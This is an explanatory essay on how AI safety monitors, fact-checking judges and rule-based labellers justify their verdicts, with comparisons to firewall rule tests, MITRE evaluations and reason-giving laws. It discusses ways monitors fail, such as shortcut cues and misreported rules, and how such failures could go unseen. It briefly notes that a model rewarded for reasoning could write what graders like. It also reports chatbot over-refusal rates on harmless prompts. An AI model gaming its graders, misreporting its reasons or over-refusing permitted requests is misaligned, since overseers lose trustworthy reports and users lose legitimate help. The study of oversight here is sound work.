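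- **Coverage:** to call a claim supported, the judge must report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts.
- **Conflict:** the verdict must be "conflicting evidence" if, and only if, there are passages on both sides.
- **Attribution:** if the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks that the passages establish who said what and when.

If a verdict fails any rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information".

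The researchers tested 293 claims, 193 based on Wikipedia and 100 from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. They used small stores of relevant evidence to make the right passages easy to find. The rules replaced 24 verdicts:

| Rule | Correct verdicts removed | Wrong verdicts corrected | Wrong verdicts replaced by another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Conflict | 0 | 3 | 2 |
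| Attribution | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The coverage rule never applied. Overall, the rules removed 10 correct verdicts and 14 wrong ones, and the number of correct answers fell from 220 to 215. On the real-world claims, it fell from 71 to 65.

More than half of the verdicts the rules removed were wrong, compared with about a quarter of all the judge's verdicts. But removing a wrong verdict corrects the answer only when the right answer is "not enough information", which was the case for five of the 14.

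### When the trade is worthwhile

Accuracy treats a wrong verdict and an unnecessary "not enough information" as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose a wrong verdict costs w and an unnecessary abstention costs a. The rules avoided 14 wrong verdicts and created 19 unnecessary abstentions, 10 in place of correct verdicts and nine in place of wrong ones. They are worth having if

14w > 19a,

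which means that a wrong verdict must be at least 1.4 times as bad as an unnecessary abstention. For a fact-checker that might call a true claim false in public, that seems a low bar.

Whoever designs a safety monitor also has to decide what happens to a rejected flag. If the system drops it, a correct flag with a faulty reason becomes a missed violation. If the system sends it to a person, that person has to spend time reviewing it. The fact-checking figures can't settle which is better, because they don't measure how harmful a missed violation would be.

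The figures also come from a small study. Pavlíček and colleagues had used the same claims while developing the system, and they describe their findings on validation as exploratory.

### How the rules removed correct verdicts

The attribution rule caused most of the loss in correct answers. Without it, the other rules would have left 221 correct answers, one more than with no rules at all. The attribution rule sometimes misread a word by ignoring its context, as when it treated "states" as a reporting verb in a claim that 35% of Nigeria's revenue goes to states. A developer who saw only the total might conclude that requiring evidence was a bad idea, when the problem was one badly designed check.

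The matching-passage rule removed two correct verdicts because the evidence was split between two passages. The judge marked each passage as partial support, so neither passed alone. A monitor could easily have the same problem when a name and an address appear in separate messages.

In five other cases, the judge's reasoning and passages implied the right verdict, but its final answer was the opposite. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed. The judge found a passage that refuted this and explained why, then answered "supported". The program detected the contradiction but could only change the answer to "not enough information". Using the verdict that the passages implied would have corrected all five answers.

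That repair isn't always safe. The researchers gave ten judges, including the original model, identical evidence and applied the rules without the attribution check. They found 27 verdicts that contradicted every passage the judge was confident about. The passages implied the right answer in 19 of those 27 cases.

Across the ten judges, the rules removed 57 correct verdicts and 57 wrong ones, and corrected only 22 of the wrong ones. One judge gained four correct answers, while another lost 15, almost entirely because it reported low coverage for claims it had judged correctly. The number of correct verdicts lost to a rule therefore depends on how well the model fills in the form that the rule checks, and a developer who changes the model needs to measure that number again.

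### What an evidence check can't catch

The program checks the evidence the judge cites, which may not be what the verdict depended on. For example, the forum could require the monitor to name the right rule and quote a sentence that breaks it before accepting a flag.

| Monitor | What its verdict depends on | Flag on the tenant's post |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Address | accepted |
| Misfiling | Address | **rejected** |
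| Misquoting | Address | **rejected** |
| Shortcut | Anger at a landlord | **accepted** |

The check rejects correct flags from two monitors that reacted to the address and accepts one from the monitor that didn't. It would work better on an angry complaint that contains no address. The shortcut monitor would flag that post too, but it would have no address to quote, so the check would block the false alarm unless the monitor made one up. An evidence check can therefore reduce the harm a shortcut causes, even though the monitor still uses the shortcut.

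### Recording the rule that produced a label

In another design, the language model only records facts about the text, and an ordinary program works out the verdict from them. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) uses this design to label chatbot training data, where each label identifies the better of two responses to a prompt.

Llama-3.3-70B fills in six attributes of the prompt, such as its topic and whether it asks for actionable steps, and four of each response, such as whether it is a refusal. Eight written rules use these attributes to give each response one of five verdicts, ranked from helpful compliance down to harmful compliance. The response with the higher-ranked verdict wins. The system stores the attributes, the rule that applied and the verdicts, so anyone can recompute the label without running the language model again.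 Lyu and Rahmani recomputed all 465 labels this way and got the same results.

They also used an automated logic solver to prove that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same attributes. When two rules with the same verdict apply, the system records only the first, but the stored attributes make it possible to find the other.

As with GAVEL, the recorded rule really did produce the label, but the program can apply a rule correctly to wrong facts. Suppose a student asks, for a history essay, why arsenic was so popular with Victorian poisoners. One mistaken attribute reverses the label:

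| | "Asks for actionable steps" recorded as no | Recorded as yes |
|---|---|---|
| A response that refuses | Unjustified refusal | Justified refusal |
| A response that answers | Helpful compliance | Harmful compliance |
| Preferred response | **The answer** | **The refusal** |

Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's labels for the six prompt attributes with the judgments of six human raters on 200 prompts. The model agreed with the raters on every usable example for fictional framing, but on only 76% for actionable steps. In all 43 errors on actionable steps, the model marked the prompt as asking for steps and the raters did not. The study didn't measure how many final labels such errors changed, and nobody checked the response attributes against human judgments.

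Requiring a complete record would also have left some prompts unlabeled. For eight of the 200 prompts, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of filling in the attributes. The overall success rate was 96%, but all eight failures were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, so the system would have produced no label for over a third of that group. The prompts in the actual training set caused no such failures.

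When the same Llama model gave verdicts directly, its choice differed from the recorded label in 93 of 443 pairs. Chatbots trained on either set of labels refused about 85% of toxic prompts. The one trained on the recorded labels refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, compared with 45.6% for the one trained on the direct verdicts. This comparison used pairs chosen from those the rules could label, so it may favour the rules. The refusal rates also don't measure whether the answers were safe or useful, and most of the answers to harmless prompts were cut off at the length limit.

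## What working moderation and security systems record about their reasons

Lyu and Rahmani's system stores the rule behind each label, which is unusual for AI training data but common in web security. A web application firewall reads requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. Its log lists each matching rule by number, so developers can test whether the right rule fired.

### Testing which firewall rule fired

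The *CRS Documentation* describes OWASP CRS, formerly the Core Rule Set, as a free collection of firewall rules that aims to detect many kinds of attack with few false alarms. The simplest way to test such rules is to send an attack and see whether the firewall blocks it. By 2017, the project's tests could also require a particular log entry to be present or absent (OWASP CRS, 2017).

*Go-FTW*, the documentation for a program that runs these tests, gives two examples for the same rule:

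| Request | Required response | Required log |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 403 (refused) | Rule 942100 fired |
| Harmless request for item 123 | 200 (delivered) | Rule 942100 did not fire |

Rule 942100 checks requests for SQL injection, an attempt to slip in database commands. An attack can match more than one rule, so if somebody broke rule 942100 while editing it, another rule might still block the attack with the same 403 response. The fault would then show only in the log.

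OWASP CRS's *Testing the Rule Set* gives instructions for testing on one's own server. The firewall runs in a mode that records matches without blocking anything, so the tester has to rely on the log. Each test request carries a marker, which an extra rule copies into the log so that the test program can find the entries for that request.

The project keeps the tests in files numbered by rule and runs them automatically. It asks rule writers to add tests in which the rule should fire and tests in which it shouldn't, to avoid surprises later. This mainly helps with maintenance, because when a test fails after a change, the developers know which rule to look at.

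The tests can also fail when the rules stay the same but the software running them changes. The project supports one version of the firewall engine, and some tests fail on another version that isn't fully compatible with it. Users can put those tests on an ignore list with a note about the known bug. A developer who replaces the language model behind an AI monitor but keeps the policy faces a similar problem. A list of the rules that the new model gets wrong would be more useful to that developer than a report that recall has dropped by two points.

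A firewall rule can also depend on a cue, because it is only a pattern that its author hopes will match attacks. The harmless request in the example contains nothing suspicious, so even a crude rule that matched the word "union", which is also a database command, would not flag it. A bookshop customer's search for "credit union history" would be a harder test because it is harmless but contains that word.

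### Grading how precisely a product identifies an attack

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, tests commercial security products by imitating the methods of known attackers. It grades the products using ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' behaviour. In the catalogue, a tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some stage of an attack, and a technique is how the attacker tries to achieve it.

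Sophos, one of the 11 vendors in the 2025 round, describes four grades for each action that MITRE's testers carried out, plus a category for actions they couldn't assess. Suppose an attacker copies passwords from a computer's memory. The alerts below are hypothetical:

| Grade | What the product identifies | Example of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The attacker's method | "A program copied passwords from memory" |
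| Tactic | The attacker's aim, but not the method | "A program is trying to steal passwords" |
| General | Only that something is suspicious | "A program is behaving suspiciously" |
| None | Nothing | No alert |

Sophos reports that its product raised an alert for all 90 actions and earned the Technique grade for 86 of them. It advertises the 90 alerts as 100% detection, but 90 vague alerts would also have counted as 100%, because all three kinds of alert count as detections. The count of Technique grades is therefore more useful to a buyer. Sophos also specifies that the 100% comes from a run labelled "Configuration Change", so a buyer should check how the product did with its original settings.

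MITRE (2025) said it had rebalanced the detection tests towards alerts that give security teams enough context to act, which helps reduce alert fatigue. An analyst who learns that a program copied passwords from memory can have those passwords changed straight away, but one who learns only that the program looks suspicious has to investigate first, and may have hundreds of similar alerts to get through. MITRE's grades therefore mostly measure whether an alert is useful to the person who receives it, whereas the firewall tests check that each rule works.

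Precise alerts are of little use if most of them are false. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* reports that William Booth, who runs the evaluations, said some products in an earlier round had higher false positive rates than detection rates. If these rates are the shares of harmless and malicious actions that set off an alert, those products did worse than one that raised alerts at random, and the grades for correctly detected attacks wouldn't show this.

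The grades also don't show what a detection depended on. A product might recognise the tool that MITRE's testers used and attach the name of the right technique. It would earn the top grade, then miss an attacker who used the same technique with another tool. To find out, testers would have to repeat the action with a different tool and check whether the product raised the same alert.

### Laws that require reasons

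The record in these security tests is for the people who run the system, but moderation law also gives the person affected a right to it. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services that host users' content to send the person affected a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict something as illegal or against their terms. The statement must cover the facts the service relied on, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and why the content conflicts with that ground. Under Article 24, online platforms, except those run by small companies, must also submit these statements to the European Commission, which publishes them in its Transparency Database.

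Researchers can use the database to count how often a platform cites each ground, but not to check whether the ground was right in a particular case, because the database doesn't include the removed content.

The affected user does have the content. If the forum had to send such a statement to the tenant based on the misfiling monitor's output, it would accuse the tenant of making a threat, which the tenant could easily contest. With the shortcut monitor, the forum would cite rule 2 and the landlord's address, and neither the tenant nor a regulator would see anything wrong with the statement.

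US lending law is stricter about this. A lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the official commentary on the rule, Regulation B, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, so they have to be faithful as well as plausible. A lender with a simple scoring formula can meet this requirement by calculating which factors lowered the applicant's score the most. A lender that asked a language model for a decision and an explanation would have no such calculation, and Claude Sonnet 4's two accounts of the same applicant's debts suggest how wrong the explanation could be.

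### What OpenAI discloses about its monitors

OpenAI has published one measure that comes close to scoring the reason for a label. Multi-policy accuracy, from its gpt-oss-safeguard report, requires the right label under every policy at once. The table compares it with F1 on two ordinary test sets. Safety Reasoner is the internal tool on which OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard, and gpt-oss-120b is the general model it trained to make the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

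| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

Even OpenAI's best model got every label right in only about half of the cases. This sounds much worse than an F1 above 80%, but the two can't be compared directly. If a model labels each policy correctly with probability a, and its errors on different policies are independent, then with K policies

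multi-policy accuracy = aᴷ.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. A score of 46.3% would mean that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was right about 86% of the time on each policy if there were five policies, and 96% if there were 20.

The same arithmetic affects comparisons between models. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b leads gpt-oss-120b by about 2.5 points on the two ordinary test sets, but by almost 14 on multi-policy accuracy. All-or-nothing scoring could account for most of the wider gap. With ten policies, the two multi-policy scores would correspond to about 93% and 89% accuracy on each policy, a difference of only about 3 points. The wider gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the extra training mainly taught the model to tell policies apart.

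The ranking also depends on the measure. gpt-5-thinking beats gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on ToxicChat but loses to it on multi-policy accuracy. The test sets differ, so the scoring may not be the only cause. Still, a developer with a dozen policies would have reason to give more weight to the multi-policy result.

Multi-policy accuracy is still less specific than a rule-identifier test, because a policy can contain many rules and a model can label the policy correctly while misapplying them. The SafePyramid benchmark scores the same model on individual rules, which is closer to what the firewall testers do. OpenAI's figure also doesn't distinguish a model that misses real violations from one that adds false ones, because a single error of either kind fails the whole case.

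OpenAI says it trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts, and that this taught the model to reason about how the policy leads to its judgment. The scores above can't confirm the second claim because they cover only the labels. After training on verdicts alone, Wang and colleagues' judges gave fewer of the reasons that people gave, so better labels don't guarantee better reasoning.

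OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard, and links this choice to the wider concern that training decisions can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A model rewarded for convincing reasoning might learn to write what the grader likes, regardless of what decided the verdict. The drawback of leaving the reasoning out of the reward is that nothing in training directly discourages the model from misstating the policy, which OpenAI warns can happen.

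A developer may also have to choose between a readable reason and a better verdict. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks, but such a classifier can't cite the policy. In some areas, including self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out the relevant content, then has Safety Reasoner review it against the detailed policy.

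OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's own AI agents that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally a human response. In such a system, the explanation that reaches a person may not come from the component that raised the alarm. For example, a probe could react to a harmless phrase in a session, and an investigating agent could then find a real violation elsewhere in it. The final report would be correct and well supported, but it wouldn't show that the probe had flagged the session for the wrong reason. Testers would have to score each stage separately to catch that mistake.

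OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are especially useful for checking the monitor's reasons because people already know what the agent did, whereas in live traffic they have to establish that before they can compare it with the monitor's account.

### Rules that run and rules that a model reports

A firewall logs rule 942100 because it ran that rule and found a match, so the log entry is a by-product of the decision. When a language model writes "unsafe, rule 2", the record looks similar, but the model generated the rule number as more text rather than as a by-product of its decision.

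Arunkumar V's study of denied applications measures how far a model's explanation can depart from such a record. Ordinary programs made the decisions, so the researcher could calculate exactly which rules had caused each denial. Twenty language models then received the full policy, the request and the decision, and wrote explanations. Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of the explanations gave a reason that appeared in the program's trace.

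Arunkumar V recommends building explanations of eligibility decisions from the program that makes those decisions. This is possible for a benefits office and for a rule-based monitor such as GAVEL, but not when the language model makes the decision itself, because there is no trace to build the explanation from or check it against.

A reported rule can still help in an appeal, since it gives the user something specific to dispute and the reviewer a place to start. But the reason has to be complete as well as true. In Arunkumar V's study, some denials had several reasons. Among the explanations of these denials that fully covered at least one real reason, 37% cited nothing that the applicant could change to reverse the decision. Asking for every applicable rule helped all the open models that had room to improve.

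Records also help developers repair a policy. Suppose the forum's moderators overturn 5% of the flags under rules 1 and 2 but 40% of those under rule 3. The staff would probably find that rule 3 is badly worded, perhaps because it doesn't distinguish advertising a service from asking for one, and they could rewrite it that afternoon. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner partly because it can change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. But this kind of repair only works if the monitor names the right rule. With the misfiling monitor, complaints about rule 2 would appear under rule 1, so the staff would rewrite rule 1 instead of rule 2.

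The shortcut monitor is harder to detect from its log, because its correct flags would look just like the sound monitor's. Staff could detect it from its mistakes if they sorted the overturned flags by subject and found that nearly all were complaints about landlords. That pattern would be a reason to suspect the monitor, but it wouldn't be proof by itself, since people may argue more about those posts.

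To test the suspicion, the staff would have to rerun the monitor on some of the correctly flagged posts with the addresses removed. They can do this only if they kept the posts, the policy in force at the time, and the version of the model that gave the verdict. If the log holds only the verdict and the rule, they can answer a complaint but can't find out why the monitor flagged the post.
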